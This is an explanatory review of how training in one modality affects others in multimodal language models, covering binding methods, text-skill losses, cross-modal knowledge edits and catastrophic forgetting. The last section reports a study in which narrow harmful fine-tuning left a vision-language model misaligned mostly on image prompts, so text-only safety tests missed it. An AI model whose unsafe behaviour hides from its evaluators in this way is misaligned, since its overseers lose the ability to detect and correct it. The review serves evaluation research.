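Here $d$ is the length of a hidden state. Dividing by the vectors' lengths makes only their directions matter, since the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is $2-2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. Neither copy received the counting question or the correct counts during this training.

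The student usually counted better from code than either the original multimodal model or the text-only one. It had trained on scenes with at most four shapes, but the improvement extended to scenes with up to eight. The gains were modest when the prompt included solved examples. On unrelated text, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 59.1% on common-sense questions and from 72.5% to 70.1% on the knowledge benchmark MMLU. The drop of more than two points on MMLU is a noticeable loss for learning one narrow task, although the researchers call the declines minimal.

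The experiment shows that the hidden states for a picture contain information that can improve how a model processes text, but it doesn't show that the information has to come from a picture. A teacher given a written summary, such as "one rectangle at the top left and one trapezium at the bottom right", might have worked just as well.

### A new way to match colours and shapes

Training on images can also change how a model solves a text task that requires no visual knowledge. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) noticed that multimodal Qwen models often retrieved information from long texts better than their text-only counterparts. To find out why, they trained a small 12-layer model from scratch on an artificial task.

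The model first receives pairs such as "red circle, green triangle", then a list that assigns an item to each shape, such as "triangle: item B, circle: item A". When asked about "red", it should answer "item A". This requires binding, or linking the colour to the right shape and the shape to the right item.

A model can solve the task in two ways. Symbolic binding uses the content of the words, linking red to the circle and the circle to item A. Positional binding uses their order. The model encodes that "red" was in the first pair and, separately, that the circle listed beside item A was also in the first pair. It then selects the item whose pair number matches, without representing "red circle" as a unit. Positional binding works as long as the model has learned to handle every position in the list, so it tends to fail on longer lists.

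The researchers trained the model on text lists of up to eight pairs, then tested it on lists of up to 32. Accuracy was perfect within the training range but averaged 37.2% on longer lists. They then trained the model on the same task with pictures of coloured shapes instead of written pairs, then on a mix of 20% picture tasks and 80% text, and finally on text alone. Accuracy on the longer text lists rose to 69.5%.

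Images also make the input much longer, with 196 tokens per image for some encoders, so practice with distant positions could explain the improvement. To test this, Buzeta and colleagues trained the text-only model further with 100 meaningless noise tokens between neighbouring pairs. The model could not attend to the noise, but the pairs occupied a much wider range of positions. The table combines the results with the order of training.

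| Training after the initial text stage | Accuracy on longer lists | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 4.0 |
| Noise tokens | 57.5% | 6.8 |
| Noise tokens, pictures, then text | 69.5% | 3.3 |
| Noise tokens, pictures, text, then noise tokens again | 83.6% | 2.1 |

The models trained on pictures had already been through the noise stage, so their gain is better measured from 57.5% than from 37.2%. Measured that way, the gain is 12 points, with a combined standard error of about 7.6, so it could be due to chance. The last row is stronger evidence, because it differs from the second row by 26 points and the models in both rows finished with noise training.

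However, the picture-trained models also had an extra stage of text training before they received any pictures, in which they had to name the shape that went with a colour or the colour that went with a shape. This teaches the link that symbolic binding needs. Training a model on only noise and this extra text task would show how much the pictures added.

To identify the binding method, the researchers copied hidden states between two runs in which position and content pointed to different answers. In a simplified version, the first run contains "red circle, green triangle" and the second contains "green triangle, red circle", and both include a question about red. The second run produces a state that represents either "second pair" or "circle". When this state is copied into the first run, the model picks the triangle if the state represents "second pair" and still picks the circle if it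 represents "circle".

At the last layer, the text-only model relied almost entirely on position. Noise training made the model slightly more symbolic, and the picture-trained models were mostly symbolic. Probe results were consistent with this. In the picture-trained models, a shape's hidden state came to include its colour, while in the text-only model it contained little information about colour. The picture-trained models used a symbolic method that looked up items either by colour or by shape, depending on the image encoder and the random starting weights.

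The model kept using the new symbolic method when text training resumed, even after the researchers removed the pictures entirely. This durable change is held in the weights and appears with plain text. But the symbolic method already solved the training examples, so further text training put little pressure on the model to change methods. The result doesn't show how long the change would survive training on other tasks.

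Buzeta and colleagues suggest that pictures cause the shift because a shape can appear anywhere in an image, which makes position useless. They did not test this explanation separately. An image encoder may also help by putting colour and shape into the same vector, which does part of the binding in advance.

The noise control always used the same number of noise tokens, so the pairs stayed evenly spaced and counting them still worked. It therefore doesn't rule out irregular input as the cause of the shift. Putting a random number of noise tokens between pairs, or interrupting the list with unrelated words, would make position less reliable without any images. If either change produced the same shift, the cause would be irregular input, which text can provide as well as images.

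### The same comparison in large models

For the Qwen models, the researchers used lists of up to 400 statements. In direct retrieval, a text states where people live and the model must name one person's city. In indirect retrieval, the text also states who likes which food, and the question asks, for example, for the city of the person who likes oranges. Buzeta and colleagues report average accuracies for each generation in a workshop version of their paper. The last two columns show the ratio of symbolic to positional binding at the layer where the copied states had the largest effect.

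| Generation | Direct, text-only | Direct, multimodal | Indirect, text-only | Indirect, multimodal | Ratio, text-only | Ratio, multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 93.5% | 95.2% | 30.6% | 30.8% | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| Qwen2.5 | 96.6% | 97.7% | 34.5% | 39.9% | 1.22 | 1.28 |
| Qwen3 | 99.0% | 99.2% | 48.2% | 63.5% | 1.82 | 2.46 |

The multimodal models were more symbolic than the text-only models in all three generations, and Qwen3 had by far the largest increase in both the ratio and indirect retrieval. The two measures agreed less in the first two generations. Qwen2's ratio rose more than Qwen2.5's, but its indirect retrieval hardly changed. All the text-only models already had ratios above 1, so they did not start with the small model's purely positional method.

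Developers also change more than the input between two releases. For instance, Singh and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-VL had a training stage on long videos, and training on long inputs could improve retrieval from long texts, whatever those inputs contain. The small model is better evidence that training on pictures can change a binding method. The Qwen pairs show that a similar difference exists in practice, but not what causes it.

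### Losses and how developers limit them

Multimodal training can also make a model worse at text. Qin and colleagues note that Molmo, a multimodal model built on Qwen2, scored lower than its base model on text benchmarks such as MMLU, although it did better on their questions about categories. They add that the developers of Llama 3 cited such losses as a reason to freeze the language model during training on images. Buzeta and colleagues cite gains in mathematics and programming for NVLM, a multimodal model from Nvidia, but weaker mathematical reasoning in some LLaVA-style models.

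In *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models*, Takmaz, Bylinina and Dotlačil (2025) compared two small six-layer models with the same random starting weights. One model learned from text alone and the other from the same text plus captioned images. The researchers limited the data to 100 million words, which is closer to what a child might encounter than the trillions of words used to train large models.

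The best text-only model chose the grammatical sentence over an ungrammatical one in 74.8% of cases, and the best multimodal model did so in 73.8%. The difference is small, but the text-only model was level or ahead at most stages of training. The multimodal model was clearly better at tracking objects through a text and at answering questions about everyday knowledge. Takmaz and colleagues suggest that the detailed image descriptions helped. The text-only model never received those descriptions, so the text of the descriptions alone may explain the gain. The multimodal model also received each image as a single averaged vector, which limited what it could learn from the image.

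To recover some of the lost grammar, they combined the two models by averaging their weights:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\alpha\,\theta_{\text{text}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{multimodal}}$$

Merging the two models with $\alpha=0.3$ takes 30% of each weight from the text-only model and 70% from the multimodal one, so weights of 0.50 and 0.40 become 0.43. Merging helped preserve grammar late in training without substantially reducing the ability to match captions with images. It requires no further training, but developers need a text-only model with the same structure. The two models' shared starting weights make merging easier.

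Losses can be larger for skills that the new data doesn't exercise. In *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Arana, Etxaniz and colleagues (2025) built Basque models that accept images from Llama-3.1-8B and from Latxa, a version of Llama already adapted to Basque. Training on roughly 146,000 questions and answers about images lowered both models' accuracy on a written Basque quiz that emphasises local culture.

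Adding 29,000 text-only instructions, 17% of the resulting training set, reduced the drop in text performance, but it remained considerable, especially in Latxa. Arana and colleagues suspect that they added too little text, since earlier work, including NVLM, had avoided the drop by adding text. The Basque text instructions also clearly improved Llama's answers to Basque questions about images when the only image questions it had trained on were in English.

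The images may not have caused the loss. The researchers had machine-translated the training questions from English, and the questions contained no Basque cultural knowledge. Training on such material, with or without images, could displace the knowledge the quiz tests.

Speech training can similarly reduce a model's performance on text. In experiments by Xiang and colleagues, it lowered scores on written questions by 9 points. On one set of questions, training with LoRA instead of updating all the weights made the loss 4 points smaller for the Qwen model and 12 points smaller for the Llama model.

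The Apertus 1.5 models were trained on much more text while they learned to handle images and sound. Xu and colleagues continued training the text-only Apertus 1.0 models, using 4 trillion additional tokens for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2 trillion for the 70-billion-parameter one. The first stage mixed ordinary text with images and recordings that had no captions, and paired data came later. The finished models outperformed their predecessors on nearly every benchmark, so a model can improve on text while learning two new modalities. However, the release also included new training for following instructions and for reasoning. Isolating the effect of the new modalities would require a comparison with a model that receives the same text and later training but no images or sound.

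### Why the results differ

Much of the variation depends on whether the new training exercises a skill that the text task also needs. Questions about images often require a model to connect an object with a category or a colour, which also helps with written scenes and lists. Such questions rarely require it to turn coordinates into a picture, so it is unsurprising that shape counting does not improve. Captions also offer little practice in rare grammatical constructions or Basque history.

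The training objective also matters. Standard image training rewards correct answers about a picture that is present, but it doesn't directly reward a model for representing a written description the way it would represent the picture. Self-distillation does, which is probably why it improved shape counting when standard training had not.

Whether a model keeps its old skills depends on which weights can change and what else it is trained on. Freezing the language model prevents losses on plain text, but it also prevents the kind of gain that Buzeta and colleagues found, because the frozen weights cannot learn a new binding method. LoRA limits the change to the weights, merging them with the original weights partly reverses it, and training on additional text helps the model keep its earlier abilities.

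It is harder to attribute the gains to images than to explain the losses. Multimodal training adds text as well as images, and the comparisons of released models did not include the control described earlier, a copy of the text model trained on a text version of the same data. If such a copy of Qwen2.5-7B improved on TaxonomiGQA as much as Qwen2.5-VL-7B did, the gain would not require images.

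## How far fine-tuning in one modality reaches into the others

Developers often fine-tune a model after its main training, for example to correct a fact, remove personal data or add a skill. Fine-tuning may need only a few thousand examples, often in a single modality, but the weights it changes also process other kinds of input. A correction made through text may not hold when a user asks the question aloud, and fine-tuning may damage skills that the examples didn't cover.

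### Edits that hold mainly in text

In *Multimodal View Training*, Kulshreshtha, Kaswan and colleagues (2026) tested how far fine-tuning in one modality carries over to others in Qwen3-Omni, an open 30-billion-parameter model that accepts text, images and sound. They used LoRA to teach it 1,000 new answers to factual questions, for instance that Paola Pezzo is a citizen of Sweden instead of Italy. Then they asked the same questions as text, synthetic speech and an image of the printed words.

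Averaged over four ways of training on text, the edits succeeded on 96.0% of written questions, 37.5% of spoken ones and only 7.4% of those shown as images. (The score is the share of the new answer's words that appear in the model's reply in the right order, so partly correct replies earn some credit.)

An edit can fail in speech because it did not carry over, or because the model answers spoken questions badly in general. Unrelated questions help separate these causes. After plain text training, the model scored 17.5% on them in writing, 15.9% in speech and 5.8% as images. Speech lowered the score only slightly, so edits must fail in speech mostly because they did not carry over. Images lowered it by two-thirds, so edits fail there partly because the model has general difficulty with questions that appear only in a picture.

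Training the model through text to forget facts also had uneven effects across text, speech and images. The researchers taught the model facts about invented authors, then trained it to forget some of them. They compared the result with a model that had never learned those facts, using a statistical test whose p-value is small when the two models clearly differ. After ordinary text training, the p-value was 0.14 for written questions, 0.016 for spoken ones and 0.012 for images, so at the usual threshold of 0.05 the test would detect a difference only for speech and images. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that the model still holds the facts, but a developer who checked the removal of personal data only with written questions would miss it.

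### Three presentations of one question

To make edits hold in every modality, Kulshreshtha and colleagues trained the model on each question as text, speech and an image of the words, always with the same written answer. Only the LoRA weights in the shared language model changed. If $L_m$ is the loss for modality $m$, the combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\tau\log\Big(\frac{1}{3}\sum_{m}e^{L_m/\tau}\Big)$$

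When $\tau$ is very large, all three presentations count equally. A smaller $\tau$ gives more weight to the presentation the model does worst on. With losses of 1, 2 and 3 and $\tau=1$, the weights are 9%, 24% and 67%. In the adaptive version, $\tau$ fell from 1.0 to 0.1 during training, which shifted nearly all the weight to the worst presentation.

The table gives the percentage of edits that succeed with plain text training, with text training that adds one paraphrase of each question, and with the adaptive version of the new method.

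| Test question | Trained on text only | Text and a paraphrase | Three presentations | Three presentations and a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, written | 95.2 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Original, spoken | 28.7 | 48.2 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Original, as an image | 4.9 | 11.7 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| Reworded, written | 61.8 | 86.7 | 87.0 | 96.3 |
| Reworded, spoken | 24.0 | 39.7 | 80.0 | 93.2 |
| Reworded, as an image | 4.6 | 9.3 | 59.1 | 77.6 |

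The near-perfect scores on the original questions do not show transfer between modalities, because the model had trained on those exact questions in all three forms. The reworded questions are a better test, although their recordings and images used the same voice and font as in training. A stricter experiment would train on text and speech alone and then test on images.

### Are extra modalities better than paraphrases?

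Extra modalities clearly helped with spoken and pictured questions, but for written questions they had no clear advantage over a paraphrase. Edits succeeded on 87.0% of reworded questions with three presentations and 86.7% with text and one paraphrase. On questions about the invented authors, three presentations scored 57.5% in the adaptive version and 50.7% with equal weights, compared with 54.6% for paraphrasing and 42.3% for text alone.

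Combining paraphrasing with the extra modalities gave the best results, with 96.3% on reworded edits and 73.9% on the invented authors. But the combination gave the model four versions of each question, while paraphrasing alone gave it two. The amount of training also differed, because the researchers trained each model until it stopped improving on held-out rewordings. Training a model on the original and three paraphrases, for the same number of steps, would show whether the extra modalities contribute anything that more paraphrases would not.

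Not every kind of variation was enough. Two methods that add random noise to the text vectors reached only 62.4% and 68.1% on reworded edits.

The benefit for text also appeared in four models that accept only text, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Kulshreshtha and colleagues temporarily attached an image encoder and a speech encoder to each model, trained it on the three presentations, and then removed the encoders. Success on reworded edits was on average 23.3 points higher than after text-only training. Because the encoders had been removed, this improvement came from changes to the language model's own weights. Paraphrasing was not tested on these models, so training on a second wording might have helped as much.

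To explain the benefit, the researchers split each example's gradient, the direction in which it pushes the weights, into a part for the fact and a part for its presentation. They then derive how much of the improvement on a training question carries over to a reworded one:

$$\nu=1-\frac{1-\rho}{1+\Pi}$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of the original wording's part that also applies to the reworded question, and $\Pi$ grows as training includes more varied presentations. If every part has length 1 and the presentation parts are at right angles, $\Pi$ equals the number of presentations. If $\rho$ is also 0, half of the improvement carries over after training on one presentation and three-quarters after training on three.

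In the formula, a paraphrase counts as a second presentation even though it is in the same modality. It adds less only if its part of the gradient overlaps with the original's. With a cosine of 0.8 between the two parts, $\Pi$ is 1.11 instead of 2, and 53% of the improvement carries over instead of 67%. The theory therefore supports varied training examples in general, and images or speech in particular only if they differ more from the original than a paraphrase does.

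Gradient measurements partly support this account. For each edit, the researchers compared the gradient of the original question with that of a reworded written question about the same fact. The average cosine was 0.71 when the original was text, 0.46 when it was speech and 0.35 when it was an image, compared with 0.00 for unrelated facts. How well text-trained edits carried over to other forms of the question followed the same order. But questions about the same fact also share an answer, which could make their gradients similar even if the model processed the questions differently. Comparing gradients for questions about different facts that have the same answer would test this.

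### Training on pictures of text

In *See the Text*, Xing, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested transfer in the opposite direction, from images of text to ordinary text. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the same 145,000 instructions and written answers. One copy received the instructions as text and the other received them as images. The table shows each copy's percent accuracy on plain-text test questions.

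| Test | Before training | Trained on text | Trained on images of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 41.92 | 42.06 | 42.54 |
| Natural Questions | 29.31 | 29.75 | 30.18 |
| PopQA | 24.64 | 24.96 | 25.21 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 28.80 | 30.00 | 31.42 |
| MMLU | 61.91 | 62.21 | 62.34 |

The copy trained on images scored higher on all five tests, by 0.13 to 1.42 points. Xing and colleagues suggest that learning to handle both formats gives the model a richer understanding. Both copies were trained on the same content, and the images had the smaller token budget. In a separate measurement on TriviaQA, an image of text took less than a quarter as many tokens as the text.

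Confirming such small differences would take repeated training runs, and the paper doesn't report run-to-run variation. On MMLU's full set of about 14,000 questions, 0.13 points would be about 18 questions. The two copies also differed in which weights could adapt. Training on images changed both the image encoder and the language model, while training on plain text changed only the language model, because text never passes through the encoder. The language model may have changed less in the image-trained copy because the encoder adapted too. Freezing the encoder in both copies would remove this difference.

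The safer conclusion is that training on images of text did not harm these text skills. This contrasts with the edits that barely carried over to images, but the tasks also differ. Following instructions is a general skill the model already had in text, whereas each edit replaces one specific answer.

### An image skill that erased a language

In models that generate both images and text, training for one kind of output can damage the other. Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in Janus-Pro-7B in their paper *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*. Janus-Pro-7B has separate components for reading and generating images, but it uses the same language model for both tasks, and the experiments changed only that language model.

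Text skills were measured by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. Training on Welsh articles lowered perplexity on other Welsh articles from 40.7 to 9.6 while changing the size of the weights by only 1.9%. Scores for knowledge and image understanding changed by no more than the measurement error. Training the original model to generate anime-style images did not harm its text skills either.

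The researchers then trained the same LoRA weights on three tasks in a row, in two different orders. The table gives the perplexity after each task.

| Training so far | Welsh | Medicine | General English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 12.8 | 13.7 |
| Welsh | 9.6 | 12.1 | 12.2 |
| Welsh, anime images | 4,634 | 140 | 230 |
| Welsh, anime images, medicine | 40.8 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Medicine | 40.8 | 8.7 | 11.9 |
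| Medicine, anime images | 279,441 | 13,513 | 1,950 |
| Medicine, anime images, Welsh | 9.6 | 10.9 | 12.4 |

Training on the second task caused the collapse, and training on the third restored the model's general English. After Welsh and anime, the model answered an English prompt with only blank space, although it still generated images in the new style. By the end of this sequence, its Welsh was no better than before any training. In the other order, some of the medical training seems to have survived, since the final value of 10.9 is below the 12.1 that Welsh training alone produced.

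Standard benchmarks did not reliably reveal the collapse. After fine-tuning on medicine and anime, accuracy on questions about objects in images fell from 86.8% to 81.9%. After fine-tuning on Welsh and anime, it went from 87.0% to 87.3%, even though the model could no longer write. These benchmarks compare the probabilities of fixed answers, so they don't require the model to produce text.

Colasurdo and colleagues trace the damage to the training objective, which in simplified form is

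$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{CE}+\lambda_{\text{text}}\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{text}}+\lambda_{\text{image}}\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{image}}$$

CE is the ordinary loss on the new examples. Each KL term grows as the model's predictions for text or image tokens move away from the original model's. In a normal image run $\lambda_{\text{text}}$ is zero, so the loss doesn't penalize changes in the text predictions.

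To fix this, they repeated the anime step after Welsh with $\lambda_{\text{text}}=1$, using ordinary English articles. General English ended at 13.5 instead of 230, and the model learned the style as well as before. Lowering the learning rate to a fifth of its value worked poorly because Welsh still rose to 669 and the model hardly learned the style.

With the added term, Welsh perplexity ended at 169, far below the 4,634 reached without it but still four times the original value. The term pulls predictions towards those of the original model, which was poor at Welsh. It might protect the new skill if it used Welsh articles and pulled towards the Welsh-trained model instead. The researchers tried the remedy only in the sequence that began with Welsh, where benchmark scores had not fallen, so its effect on the drop in scores in the other sequence is unknown.

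It's also uncertain whether the switch to images caused the damage. The middle task was always anime, and all three tasks reused the same small set of added LoRA weights. Training on three text tasks in sequence, or giving each task its own LoRA weights, would show how much of the damage depends on changing modality.

### Welsh that never reached the pictures

Janus-Pro generates images with the same weights that were trained on Welsh, so the training might also have helped it follow Welsh image prompts. To test this, Colasurdo and colleagues scored how well images generated from Welsh prompts matched the English versions of those prompts. Welsh training raised the average score from 10.7 to 11.1, which closed only 3% of the gap to images from English prompts. Scores improved for only 18 of 30 prompts, not many more than the 15 expected by chance. Images from unrelated Welsh prompts all resembled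 what the model produced from an empty prompt.

Little in the training would have helped the model do better. It learned to continue Welsh encyclopaedia articles, and no example linked a Welsh word to an English one or to a picture. Even its Welsh text remained repetitive. The result shows that shared weights alone do not transfer a language learned from text to image generation, but a model trained to translate Welsh into English might transfer more.

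The researchers also asked 28 yes-or-no questions in Welsh about pictures and found no improvement. That test tells us little about vision, because the original model had trouble with the Welsh questions themselves. It scored 53.6% both with the pictures and with English sentences in their place.

### Whether separate weights prevent the damage

If the damage occurs through shared weights, models that use separate weights for reading and generating images should suffer less. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Adaptation Across Modalities*, compared four models that differ in this respect. They trained each model on seven image-understanding tasks and on generating 19 specific visual concepts, such as a particular object, using 6 to 10 pictures per concept.

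Learning the concepts lowered accuracy on the understanding tasks by 3.6 points in Chameleon, which shares all its weights, and by 2.4 points in OmniDiffusion, which shares nearly as much. Janus-Pro lost almost nothing, and BAGEL's accuracy couldn't change because the training changed only weights it uses for generating images. Training on understanding also harmed the generated concepts most in Chameleon and hardly at all in BAGEL. This order is what we would expect if shared weights caused the harm, but the comparison can't establish that because the four models also differ in training and in how they generate images.

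The result for Janus-Pro seems to contradict the collapse that Colasurdo and colleagues found in the same model, but the two studies trained it differently. Wang and colleagues tuned the settings for each model, used far fewer pictures per concept, and mixed in unrelated examples because training was unstable without them. Those examples may have preserved the model's other skills, as the extra KL term did.

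Forgetting within a modality was often worse than forgetting across modalities. After learning 18 more concepts, the models scored 84 to 90% lower on how well their images matched the first concept. On the understanding tasks, they lost an average of 5 to 10 percentage points. Wang and colleagues conclude that generation is more fragile than understanding, but the two figures are hard to compare because the first is a relative drop and the second is an absolute one. The models also learned more concepts than tasks, with much less data for each concept.

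They also report that the first thing models forget is what fine-tuning added. In Chameleon, the three tasks that had improved most, by about 45 points each, later lost 11.5 to 18.3 points, while tasks with smaller gains lost little. This is partly unavoidable, since a task that barely improved has little gain to lose.

### Problems that a text-only test can miss

A developer who fine-tunes a model on images also needs to know whether any resulting unsafe behavior appears in text as well. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) tested Gemma3-4B on unrelated questions after training it on harmful examples with images from one narrow subject. Another model rated how harmful or otherwise misaligned each answer was, from 0 to 100.

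With the main settings, the average score was 70.7 on questions with images and 41.2 on text-only questions. With the fewest added weights, the scores were 39.1 and 1.2, so a developer who tested that model only on text would have concluded that it was safe.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The two tests used different questions, which may account for some of it. The rating instructions also counted misdescribing a picture as a possible sign of misalignment, which can raise the score only when there is a picture. In one case, a fine-tuned model described a skydiving scene that wasn't in the image, and its answer scored 95, though the error may be partly a failure of perception.

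The scores also use the worst of three answers to each question. If a model gave a harmful answer 20% of the time, at least one of three answers would be harmful 49% of the time. This inflates the scores but does not create the trends, which also appear when the three answers are averaged.

The researchers also report that ten directions captured 60 to 70% of the variation in the model's hidden states when it gave harmful answers, and they infer that the harmful behaviour occupies a small part of the hidden-state space. But hidden states often vary mainly along a few directions whatever the model is doing, so to support the inference, the researchers would also need to show how much of the variation ten directions capture when the original model gives ordinary answers.

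An image can shift refusals even without fine-tuning, so evaluators could measure the gap more cleanly by asking identical questions before and after fine-tuning, with the controls described earlier (a written description of the image and a blank image). Raters should score errors about the picture separately from harmful content. To test edited or deleted facts in a similar way, evaluators could ask each question in every modality the model accepts, in wordings not used in training.
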